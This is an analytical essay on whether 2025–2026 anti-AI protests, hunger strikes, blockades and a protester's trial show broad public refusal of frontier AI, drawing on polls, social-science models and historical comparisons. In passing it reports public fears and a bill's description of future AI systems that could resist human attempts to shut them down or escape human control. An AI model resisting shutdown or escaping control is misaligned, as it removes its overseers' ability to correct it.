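The campaigns in the study were trying to bring down a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. A huge crowd can help because a ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to act against a movement that includes their relatives. AI companies depend instead on researchers, investors and computer chips. A researcher who resigns is the nearest equivalent to a soldier who changes sides, and Coxon resigned without a crowd outside. Several governments would also have to agree to a global pause,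 and even a very large march in London would put little pressure on the Chinese government.

The 3.5 percent figure has exceptions even among revolutions. In 2020 Chenoweth identified two campaigns that had failed despite passing it, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, and cautioned that it was a description of past movements, not a prescription for new ones. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent. The ones that did were probably very popular already, in which case their strength partly explains the size of their crowds.

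Campaigns with smaller aims vary even more. A letter from the Saami Council helped stop a balloon flight. London's march against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003 drew about 750,000 people by police estimates, more than 1 percent of the UK population, but the war began the following month.

The 3.5 percent figure is about whether a movement wins and doesn't measure public agreement with it. A movement of that size could defeat a government even if most people stayed at home and disapproved of the movement.

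### How the marches against nuclear weapons began

Britain's movement against nuclear weapons started about as small as PauseAI UK. In January 1952 eleven pacifists sat down outside the War Office in London. Three years later there was still no mass movement, so PauseAI UK has grown faster over the same length of time. At Easter 1958 several thousand people joined the first big march between London and the weapons research center at Aldermaston. By 1960 tens of thousands filled Trafalgar Square for the rally at the end of the march.

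Alarming events came before much of the growth, as they did in September 2026. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 spread radioactive ash over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Britain began testing its own hydrogen bombs in 1957. The organizers of 1958 could appeal to a public that already knew what the weapons did.

A turnout of two in the first year and at most 1,000 in the fourth is therefore no reason to expect the AI protests either to stay small or to grow. People remember the sit-down of 1952, which began with eleven people, because a large movement followed, but they have forgotten most of the other protests that started that small.

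The comparison also shows that even a very large protest is weak evidence of majority opinion. The marches to Trafalgar Square were, at their largest, dozens of times the size of any AI protest so far, yet polls at the time found that most people in Britain did not want the country to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally.

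## Whether the protesters resemble the public

Whether AI protesters resemble the public in age, education, occupation and politics is a separate question from whether the public shares their view. If a village's pensioners march to save a bus route, they are not typical of the village, but most of their neighbors may agree with them.

Whether protesters share the public's views matters more for public acceptance than whether they resemble the public in other ways. Even a crowd that matched the census perfectly would be a poor sample of opinion, because everyone in it chose to come. Polling firms can correct a sample that has too many graduates, but not one that people joined because of the opinion the poll measures. Resemblance still has some value, because if objectors come from many occupations and both main parties, their objection is harder to attribute to the interests or habits of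 one group.

### Who marches

No researcher appears to have published a survey of the people at an AI protest. Most descriptions of the protesters come from the protest groups and from reporters, who talk to whoever is willing.

The leaders are unusual. According to PauseAI UK's fundraising page, its director, Joseph Miller, has more than four years' experience in technical AI safety research and is studying for a doctorate at Oxford. Maxime Fournes, who runs the global organization, spent about ten years in deep learning. Recruitment tends to preserve this bias, because people usually join a movement through someone they know. PauseAI's German branch, for example, finds local leaders among its existing volunteers and through effective altruism and AI safety groups. But leaders often differ from their followers, and about half the people at the London march of February 2026 came with another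 group, Pull the Plug.

Social scientists have a good method for finding out who is at a march. *Caught in the Act of Protest*, a project that began in 2009, used it at dozens of demonstrations across Europe. As the march went by, a supervisor counted rows and sent an interviewer to a particular person in every nth row, which gave all the marchers a roughly equal chance of selection. The supervisor made the choice because interviewers tend to approach people who look friendly or resemble them. The interviewers handed out questionnaires for people to complete at home and mail back.

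Most people never mailed back their forms, so the interviewers also asked some of the marchers a few questions on the spot. Very few refused. The researchers could then compare the two sets of answers to see whether, for example, older or more committed marchers were more likely to return the form.

Most AI protests are small enough for researchers to give everyone a questionnaire rather than a sample. If 45 people in a crowd of 150 replied, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, assuming they were typical of the rest. That is too wide to detect small differences, but it would show whether half the crowd worked in technology or only a tenth.

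Until somebody surveys the AI protesters, the nearest evidence comes from other movements. Clare Saunders and colleagues surveyed Extinction Rebellion activists in London in 2019 and found them highly educated and mostly on the left. The same may be true of Extinction Rebellion members who have marched against AI, but the survey is a poor guide to PauseAI, which tries to stay out of party politics.

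### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder and also supports PauseAI US, a separate group. In September 2025 PauseAI announced that it was using the institute's money to hire for four paid posts, including a policy director and leaders for its British and French chapters. In May 2026 the institute published a recommended grant of $200,000 for PauseAI US (*PauseAI US*, 2026). Elmore says the groups are nevertheless independent of the institute, and points out that PauseAI asked for an indefinite pause from the start, whereas the institute's March 2023 letter asked for six months.

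The Future of Life Institute's own money comes from more than 1,800 donations of very different sizes, according to its *Finances*. Vitalik Buterin made a major gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute refuses donations from Big Tech.

These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. PauseAI says it ran on less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026. It warned then that its money would run out in October, and asked for $300,000 a year to survive or about $1 million to grow. When PauseAI UK appealed for funds, it had enough left for about three months of minimal spending, and had raised around £13,000 in two months from individual donors and its own community. At that rate, individuals would provide about £78,000 of the roughly £100,000 the branch spends each year.

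The institute's grants do not prove that donors manufacture the protests, because a grant for staff does not explain why unpaid marchers give up their Saturdays. Money does pay for organizers, though, and a group with more organizers gets bigger crowds. Donors can also affect the protests' message by choosing which groups to fund, and their preferences may partly explain why extinction is prominent at AI protests. PauseAI, at least, does not fit Nirit Weiss-Blatt's picture of "extravagantly funded" doomers well. It cites a plan by AI lobbyists to spend more than $100 million against regulation, which is over 160 times what PauseAI itself spent in three years, although the companies' spending does not make the protesters any more representative of the public.

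Donor anonymity makes the groups harder for outsiders to check. PauseAI UK accepts gifts from people who want to stay anonymous to the public, because much of the money available to it comes on that condition. Its board vets the larger donors, and outsiders have to trust that vetting.

The institute's role also means that evidence can look more independent than it is. The institute published the pause letter, and Elmore says that polls showing agreement with the letter inspired her. The institute later funded the protest groups and published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. These connections don't make the survey wrong, but they mean that the letter, the protests and the survey are not fully independent signs of public refusal.

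### "Too fast", "pause" and "ban"

PauseAI wrote in 2025 that "the polling is clear" and that the public does not want companies to keep racing to superintelligence. Pollsters asked Americans about this in several ways in September 2026, during the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The most careful of these polls also had the mildest question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The adults came from a panel recruited by random sampling, and 64 percent of them thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right.

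Other pollsters came closer to the protesters' demands. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey about superintelligence, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. For comparison, the table also includes an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

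| Poll | People questioned | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | American adults | The pace of AI | 63% "too quickly" |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 American adults | The pace of AI | 64% "too quickly" |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favor |
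| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

The CBS result suggests that many people who think AI is moving too fast only want it to slow down, so the AP-NORC figure does not show support for a halt.

The September figure, about 65 percent, also hardly differs from Pew's figure in February. The two are not strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Leaving those people out, 75 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too quickly. The difference may come from the pollsters' methods, but there is no sign that the September warnings persuaded more people that AI was moving too fast. The warnings may instead have alarmed people who already thought so, which would explain why PauseAI UK's sign-ups jumped while the polling figure stayed about the same.

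The Bryson Gillette result is closer to PauseAI's view. A majority opposed building superintelligence, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. But someone can oppose superintelligence and still welcome new chatbots, and PauseAI's treaty would also halt many systems that fall well short of superintelligence. People can also oppose what a company does without wanting a law against it.

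The Data for Progress result looks like the strongest evidence for the protesters because it concerns an actual pause and an actual ban, but it combines the two, so a voter who liked only one might well have said yes to both. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence but pause advanced AI only until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That pause would be much easier to end than PauseAI's, because a regulator can write rules long before anyone knows how to make such systems safe. Common Dreams also describes the banned systems as capable of resisting human attempts to shut them down, and few people would want such systems if asked about them in those terms.

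The CBS and Data for Progress results are compatible, because a person can want to slow AI in general, forbid one future kind of it, and keep the models she already uses. If that is the typical view, public opinion is closer to the Sanders bill than to PauseAI's treaty, and far from Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models.

Question wording also affects these numbers. In 2023, 51 percent of respondents supported a pause on AI research in a survey with fairly neutral wording, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's polls. Support might be lower still if the question mentioned the drawbacks of a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China. About eight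 in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, but the poll did not ask respondents to choose between these aims.

The view that AI is moving too fast is common across parties and age groups. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held it. YouGov (2026) found a smaller gap around the end of May, 71 percent to 66, and majorities in every age group. Adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to think the pace was about right, by 28 percent to 18. So even if every protester were a young, left-wing programmer, most older Republicans would probably agree with them that AI is moving too fast, though they might not support pausing or stopping it.

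All of these polls are American, while the largest marches have been in London. Future Humanism, a commentary site, wrote of the February march there, "The marchers may have been hundreds. The sentiment they represent is millions." Its evidence was a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 84 percent of British people feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. The survey is a good reason to think the British distrust their government on AI, but it is not evidence that millions of them want a moratorium.

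### Different reasons for marching

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his greatest concern about AI was losing his job. He imagined "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down the interstate. Pollsters would count Theusch among the worried, and an organizer might see him as a potential supporter. But PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow systems, probably including software that only drives trucks, so Theusch could still lose his job even if the proposal were adopted in full.

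PauseAI wants to reduce several risks, but the risk of extinction drives most of its campaigning. The coalitions that formed in 2026 have much more varied concerns. According to Future Humanism, the groups behind the February march included Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns on AI's role in young people's mental health problems, and Blaksox, which is concerned about racial bias in automated systems. Other marchers that year were worried about data centers, copyright or autonomous weapons, and the unions behind Irreplaceable were worried about jobs. Even PauseAI US describes itself as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier AI for whatever reason, including artists worried about copyright and actors who want to protect their digital likenesses.

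The public's worries are mixed as well. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is some evidence against the claim that only a small group fears losing control of AI, although harming people covers much more than killing everyone.

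People can reasonably reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Jurors may agree that a defendant is guilty when one relies on the fingerprints and another on a witness. Similarly, members of a coalition express one refusal if they are all refusing the same thing. An office worker who thinks each new model will replace more people like her has a reason to oppose frontier AI itself, and so does someone who fears extinction. A family living next to a data center and an illustrator with a copyright claim may have no such reason, because a company could satisfy both of them and still build more capable systems.

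By this test the February march expressed at least two refusals, because PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug wanted different things. PauseAI says that people who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own at the assembly after the march. If so, the coalition became more united during the day. However, this is an organizer's account, and the people who stayed for the assembly were probably the most sympathetic to its cause.

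Even when a coalition agrees on a demand, the agreement may not last if its members have different reasons. Suppose everyone in a town favors a pause, a third only because of jobs, a third only because of surveillance and a third only because of extinction. If the government then guarantees everyone's income and passes a strict privacy law, support could fall to a third without anyone changing their mind about extinction. If such a crowd asks only for a pause, companies and legislators cannot tell what response would be adequate.

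PauseAI uses job losses as an accessible way to start conversations about human extinction, but it considers drifting into a general anti-AI movement one of the main ways it could fail. As the coalition widens, it resembles the public more, but its size becomes weaker evidence of support for PauseAI's own demand.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

Britain has tested how well self-selected participants reflect the public's view of a new technology. In summer 2003 the government sponsored "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether to grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and more than 36,000 people returned questionnaires. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI activists can learn from European protests against GM crops, describes AI as similar to GM crops because people saw both as revolutionary and highly profitable, and powerful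 companies were keen to deploy both.

About 86 percent of the questionnaires from the debate came from people who said they would not be happy to eat GM food, and 8 percent from people who said they would. Campaigners could reasonably have read this as a national rejection of GM food, and critics as a sign that activists had flooded the debate.

Researchers at the University of East Anglia therefore commissioned a survey from MORI, the polling firm that is now Ipsos. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that interviewers questioned 1,363 people aged 15 and over in their homes between July 19 and September 12, 2003, just after the debate ended. The sample matched the known profile of the British population. Only a little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and roughly four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. The question was worded differently from the one about eating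 GM food, so the gap is only approximate, but it is far too large for the wording alone to explain.

Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues compared the debate's questionnaires with equivalent questions from the survey in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005). They concluded that the participants were not fully representative of the public. Outright opposition was common among the public, but many people were ambivalent, seeing both risks and benefits.

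The participants were much closer to the public on other matters. Both groups worried about unknown long-term effects, and mistrust of government and large companies was common throughout the debate. In the survey, 79 percent agreed that organizations separate from government should regulate GM food. About three-quarters also thought debates of this kind would be useful for other developments in science and technology (Pidgeon 2004). The activists were thus a fair guide to what worried people and whom they mistrusted, but a far larger share of them than of the public had decided against the technology.

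The same pattern may hold for AI. The public largely agrees with the protesters that AI is moving too fast and needs to stay under human control, but is less united on what to do about it. A march is probably less representative than the GM questionnaires, because it takes most of a day and filling in a form takes a few minutes. The GM survey also shows why polls should let people say they are undecided. If Ipsos had allowed only "support" and "oppose", four in ten people would have had to choose a side, and public opinion would have seemed much more settled than it was.

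The organizers of the GM debate expected critics to say that activists would dominate it, so they also recruited 77 ordinary people to ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, so that members could look into the subject in between. Members' attitudes hardened as they learned more, and the organizers used the groups as a control to argue that the public's values were not completely different from those of an activist minority. Campbell and Townsend disputed this. According to Open University teaching material, the organizers then played down the claim that the groups proved the other participants were representative, and stressed the groups' value for tracking how views changed over the two weeks.

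That use of them was easier to defend, since 77 people are too few to represent a country. A similar exercise on frontier AI with more participants could show whether people who now say only that it is developing too fast would, as they learned more, come to favor a pause or decide that the risk is acceptable.

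## What hunger strikes, blockades and jail terms can show

A few AI protesters have starved themselves for weeks or let the police take them to jail. They are far too few to represent the public, so if their actions are good evidence about public acceptance, it must be because of the hardship the protesters accepted. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

### The fasts of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on September 1, 2025, and went 30 days on only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering people's lives and to use its resources to end the AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk human lives. Amodei could have given an explanation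 quickly, but ending the race would have taken far longer than anyone can live without food.

A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London office in support of Reichstadter. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to publicly promise the conditional pause that Trazzi's marches later demanded. Denys Sheremet fasted alongside him. Trazzi fainted after about six days and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet carried on, and Reichstadter coached him on nutrition over a video call. It is unclear how long Sheremet fasted.

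Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". He had promised to go without food until Amodei agreed to meet him, and Amodei never did. For comparison, the ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 survived 46 to 73 days without food. Reichstadter accepted a serious risk to his health, but his fast is not evidence that he was willing to die.

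### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on September 12, 2024, and the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21. The blockade that led to a conviction took place on February 22, 2025. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes how Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He, Wynd Kaufmyn and several others then sat down in front of the door.

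The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have interrupted much work, although Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, describes it as an attempt to stop employees from going to work. OpenAI called the police anyway. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the officers told the group it was on private property and could continue protesting if it moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

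The protesters' refusal to move is more informative than the blockade. They could have made the same speeches to the same people from the sidewalk without breaking the law. They stayed because they were willing to face punishment, or because they wanted to be arrested.

KQED reports that the defendants admitted what they had done and took the case to trial to draw attention to their cause. The charges also gave them a legal means of summoning Sam Altman to testify. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theater. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman received it because of the blockades. The court threw out the subpoena in December.

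Reichstadter was willing to go further than the others. He had left his two teenage children in Miami to campaign in California, and on November 21 he told Levy that he would do whatever it took, as long as it was nonviolent, because his children's lives were at stake. Less than two weeks later he announced that he would protest at OpenAI again, apparently in violation of a court order. He went, and the police arrested him on December 4. He was still in jail without bond the next day.

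### Kaufmyn's trial and sentence

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, in June 2026, more than 15 months after the blockade. The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the first over free speech concerns.

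On June 22, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that the protester was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, or 16 eight-hour days.

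She entered jail on August 14. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. It would be more accurate to call her the first person sentenced to jail for one, since Reichstadter had been in jail the previous December.

The sentence was fairly light. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year, and had guessed before the trial that she might get 30 days. A week after she entered jail, protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over the war in Gaza received 30 days, half of which they could serve through a work program, according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026). But the strength of a protest as a signal depends on the punishment the protester expects when she acts, because a sentence she did not foresee could not have deterred her. In February 2025 no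 member of Stop AI had yet stood trial in the city, and Kaufmyn may have expected no more than a citation.

### Whether the jury could consider necessity

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. This defense would have let the jurors consider how dangerous OpenAI's work is. When the trial began, Begert had not yet decided whether to allow it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

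It is uncertain whether he ever did. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, testified for the defense. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, says the jury was not convinced that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. Both suggest that the jurors heard something about the danger. But neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions an instruction on necessity.

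Testimony from Russell, a respected scientist, would also have helped show that Kaufmyn's fear was genuine, even if the judge had ruled out necessity. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains an April 30, 2026, ruling about an activist who had entered poultry farms. The court said that necessity requires an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no legal alternative, and that the activists' careful planning was evidence against an emergency. But it also held that he should have been allowed to argue that he honestly, if wrongly, believed necessity made his trespass legal. This argument was available for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was also charged with.

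Even if the jurors were allowed to consider necessity, Kaufmyn's case was weak. She had a legal alternative a few feet away, and locking an empty office on a Saturday was unlikely to prevent an emergency. So a juror could have believed that AI might kill everyone and still voted to convict her.

The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what the jurors thought about frontier AI. Their views would have been useful evidence, because courts summon jurors from the general population and a jury resembles the public more than most marches do. Stop AI had promised that "a jury of normal people" would consider the extinction threat for the first time. Kaufmyn said afterwards that the result made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors may never have had to decide whether she was right about AI. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said that the verdict sent a "resounding message" against protesters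 who endanger public safety. Her claim is about methods of protest and is not evidence that people accept the companies' work.

### The occupation in Washington

On August 10, 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that they stayed two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT planned the protest.

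The students' complaints differed from those of Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Some signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Raya Gupta, one of the organizers, talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". A limit on political donations would address the complaint about elections without slowing AI development. The arrests show that some students felt strongly enough to risk a criminal record, but they don't show that those students objected to frontier AI itself.

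Kaufmyn's motives were also mixed. She told KQED she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. But she told Morgan that for her the campaign was "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist", and blamed the problem on corporations running the world. The length of a jail term does not show which of a protester's motives mattered most.

### Sincerity and its limits

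An act is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere people are more likely to do it than insincere ones. Many people would sign a petition just to please a friend, but hardly anyone would go 30 days without food for a cause they did not care about. Reichstadter therefore almost certainly meant what he said. Polls rarely give such strong evidence of sincerity.

However, a decision to fast may depend on whether the person expects it to work, as well as on how strongly they feel. If two people are equally afraid of AI, only the one who expects Amodei to respond might think a fast is worthwhile.

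A protester may also gain something that partly makes up for the hardship. In an online forum for effective altruists, a critic of Reichstadter's fast argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by drawing attention to an extreme sacrifice, which may change other people's minds. The critic thought coercion was out of the question and attention was unlikely to help, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and the fast would mostly reach people who already agreed. The critic suspected that the real purpose was to prove loyalty to other radicals, and worried that the attention would encourage imitators.

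The critic seems to have been right about coercion. Prisoners on hunger strike have some power over a government because it is responsible for keeping them alive and will get the blame if they die. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who was on the sidewalk, and he went home without his meeting.

The prediction about attention was too pessimistic. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the fasts, so the news reached people outside the movement. It is unclear whether it changed their minds. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign a year later, but that was after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Another forum member replied that effective altruists are too quick to dismiss such tactics. The member had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that such protests work, but admitted that hunger strikes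 may be too different for the evidence to apply.

The worry about imitators came true within days, when Trazzi began to fast. The protesters could see this as a success because he went on to organize some of the largest AI protests in San Francisco, but he also fainted, which supports the critic's view that the imitation was harmful.

The suspicion that Reichstadter fasted out of loyalty to other activists is harder to test. Their admiration may have made the fast easier to bear. But he had left Stop AI the month before, so he was not fasting to keep his place in the group. The approval of a few dozen people would also be a very small reward for a month of hunger.

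Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, defends disruptive protest on different grounds. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), he suggests that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt, and draws on Clarissa Hayward's view that disruption forces people to confront what they would rather not know. If this is right, a blockade is meant to change public opinion. It can succeed only if many people are undecided or avoiding the subject, so it would be odd to treat it as proof that the public already agrees.

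Holdo also cites Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, for the idea that subjects must always be able to revoke their consent to a government. Hobbes mostly argued the opposite, that people who have authorized a ruler may not take their authorization back, though nobody has to submit to being killed. That exception fits protesters who believe AI companies are endangering their lives. But it is a right to defend oneself, and using it does not withdraw anyone else's consent.

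### Committed activists and unexpected moderates

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann worked out how much a leader should learn from a protest. In her model, each citizen has some private experience of how well a policy is working. The leader cannot observe these experiences but can see how many people protest, and protesting requires some sacrifice. Some citizens dislike the policy so much that they will protest whatever their experience. The leader expects them to turn up, so she learns nothing new from their presence and discounts it. More moderate citizens protest only if their experience has been bad. If an unexpectedly large number of them protest, the leader learns that the policy is probably failing and may change it.

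Suppose a mayor knows that 100 people will join any march against technology companies. If 110 people come, she learns about the views of only ten others. If 400 come, she learns about the views of 300 others, which is 30 times as many, even though the crowd is less than four times as large. The effort of marching keeps people with trivial complaints at home. If marching took no effort, the mayor could not tell whether the other 300 were worried or just curious.

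In Lohmann's model, committed activists may know something important about a policy, but they cannot convey it by protesting, because they would have protested anyway.

Reichstadter and Kaufmyn are committed activists. In April 2022 Reichstadter fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to ynet, Kaufmyn has spent decades protesting, including against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old who considered joining the fast outside Anthropic, had met Reichstadter at a demonstration about immigration. Kaufmyn's history makes the jailing of a 69-year-old retired teacher much weaker evidence that AI is turning ordinary people into radicals.

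Both protesters are probably sincere, since they have repeatedly suffered for what they believe. But this history makes their protests less surprising, and so weaker evidence that something about AI in particular is driving people to extremes.

Habitual protesters still provide some evidence, because they have many causes to choose from. Reichstadter moved across the country and fasted twice as long over AI as he had over the climate, so he evidently came to think AI was more urgent. His choices show how one experienced activist ranks the world's problems, although other people may rank them very differently.

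AI company employees are closer to Lohmann's moderates. Someone who has chosen to spend years building AI seems unlikely to join a campaign against it, so Coxon's resignation was more surprising than another arrest at OpenAI would have been. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so a resignation over extinction would be more surprising at an ordinary software company.

There is no sign that the prospect of jail for Kaufmyn, a woman in her late sixties, drew new people to her side. If her prosecution had brought moderates into the movement, the crowds supporting her should have grown, but Gazetteer SF counted about 20 people at City Hall on June 1, when the trial was starting, and about 20 again on June 22, after the conviction. These counts are a weak test because both events were on a Monday, when most people are at work.

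### Who pays the most

In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), the political scientist LaGina Gause argues that elected politicians should learn more from protesters who have little money, time or political influence. Protesting is harder for these people, so they will do it only when an issue matters a great deal to them, and a politician who ignores the issue may lose their votes. Gause found evidence for this in the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives, who were more likely to support the causes of protesters with fewer resources.

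A week in jail is unpleasant for anyone, but a retired person does not lose wages or risk being fired. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "not worried at all". A nurse paid by the hour might lose her job for the same offense, and a foreign engineer might lose the right to stay in the country. If people like these sat down in front of OpenAI's doors, their protest would be better evidence of strong feeling than Kaufmyn's was. Because they have more to lose, their absence from the blockades is very weak evidence that they are content.

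The occupation in Washington is somewhat better evidence by this standard, because students who will soon be looking for work have more to lose from a criminal record. Still, fewer than half of those who occupied the lobby were arrested. Gupta said that "my friends chose to risk arrest", which suggests that others chose not to. If so, counting arrests understates the number of objectors, even among people committed enough to occupy a building.

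Gause's argument applies more to politicians than to companies, because executives such as Amodei do not need votes. Stop AI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Kaufmyn said that the group was turning from AI executives to San Francisco's supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". But a supervisor would also want to know how many voters agree with Kaufmyn, and the severity of her sentence does not show that.

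### From one fast to a share of the public

Hunger strikers are extreme cases, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks, just as the height of the tallest person in a country is a poor guide to the average height. A hunger strike is still some evidence that objectors are common, because a country with many objectors is more likely to produce someone willing to fast. But nobody knows how much more likely, so the strength of this evidence is unknown.

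Suppose a country has 60 million adults, and either 5 percent of them (3 million) or 50 percent (30 million) object strongly to frontier AI. Suppose also that each objector has a one in 10 million chance of going on hunger strike, independently of the others. The expected number of hunger strikers is then 0.3 if 5 percent object and 3 if 50 percent do. The chance of at least one hunger strike is about 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number, so it is 26 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second. A hunger strike is therefore 3.7 times as likely if the larger share objects. Someone who had considered the two shares equally likely should, after learning that a hunger strike had occurred, give the larger one a probability of 79 percent.

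Suppose one objector in a million would fast. The chance of at least one fast is 95 percent if 5 percent of adults object, and a fast is practically certain if 50 percent object. A fast is then only about 1.05 times as likely in the second case as in the first, so someone who considered the two cases equally likely should, after seeing a fast, raise the probability of the second only from 50 percent to 51.

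| Objectors who would fast | Chance of a fast if 5% object | Chance of a fast if 50% object | Ratio in favor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 3% | 26% | 8.8 to 1 |
| One in 10 million | 26% | 95% | 3.7 to 1 |
| One in a million | 95% | Nearly 100% | 1.05 to 1 |

The ratio cannot exceed 10 to 1, because one case has only ten times as many objectors as the other. A fast is most informative when objectors hardly ever fast, and almost worthless when a few can be relied on to fast, as the past actions of people like Reichstadter suggest some can.

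Counting the hunger strikers does not solve the problem, because the conclusion depends on what share of objectors would fast. Suppose this imaginary country had three hunger strikers, as many as began fasting outside Anthropic and DeepMind in September 2025. If one objector in 10 million would fast, we would expect three hunger strikers with 50 percent of people objecting, and the count favors 50 percent over 5 percent by 67 to 1. If one in a million would fast, we would expect about 30 with 50 percent objecting, so a count of three overwhelmingly favors 5 percent.

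The real fasts were not independent either. Trazzi acted in support of Reichstadter, and Sheremet fasted alongside Trazzi, so it may be better to count them as one event than as three. The protests at OpenAI's doors have the same problem, because a small group who knew each other organized them and several took part more than once.

There is no reason to think that people who fear AI go on hunger strike at the same rate as people who fear climate change. A researcher could estimate the climate rate by dividing the number of hunger strikes reported in newspapers by the number of people who polls suggest are very worried. But checking whether that rate also applies to AI would require a poll of how many people strongly object to frontier AI, and with that poll the researcher would no longer need hunger strikes to estimate the number.

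## How developers and governments responded

Anthropic and Google DeepMind made no public comment during the hunger strikes of September 2025, and OpenAI called the police when protesters blocked its doors. No developer seems to have negotiated with protesters. A year later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all publicly supported slower AI development on the same Saturday. None has promised the conditional pause that Michaël Trazzi fasted for, and most of the evidence suggests that something other than protest changed their minds.

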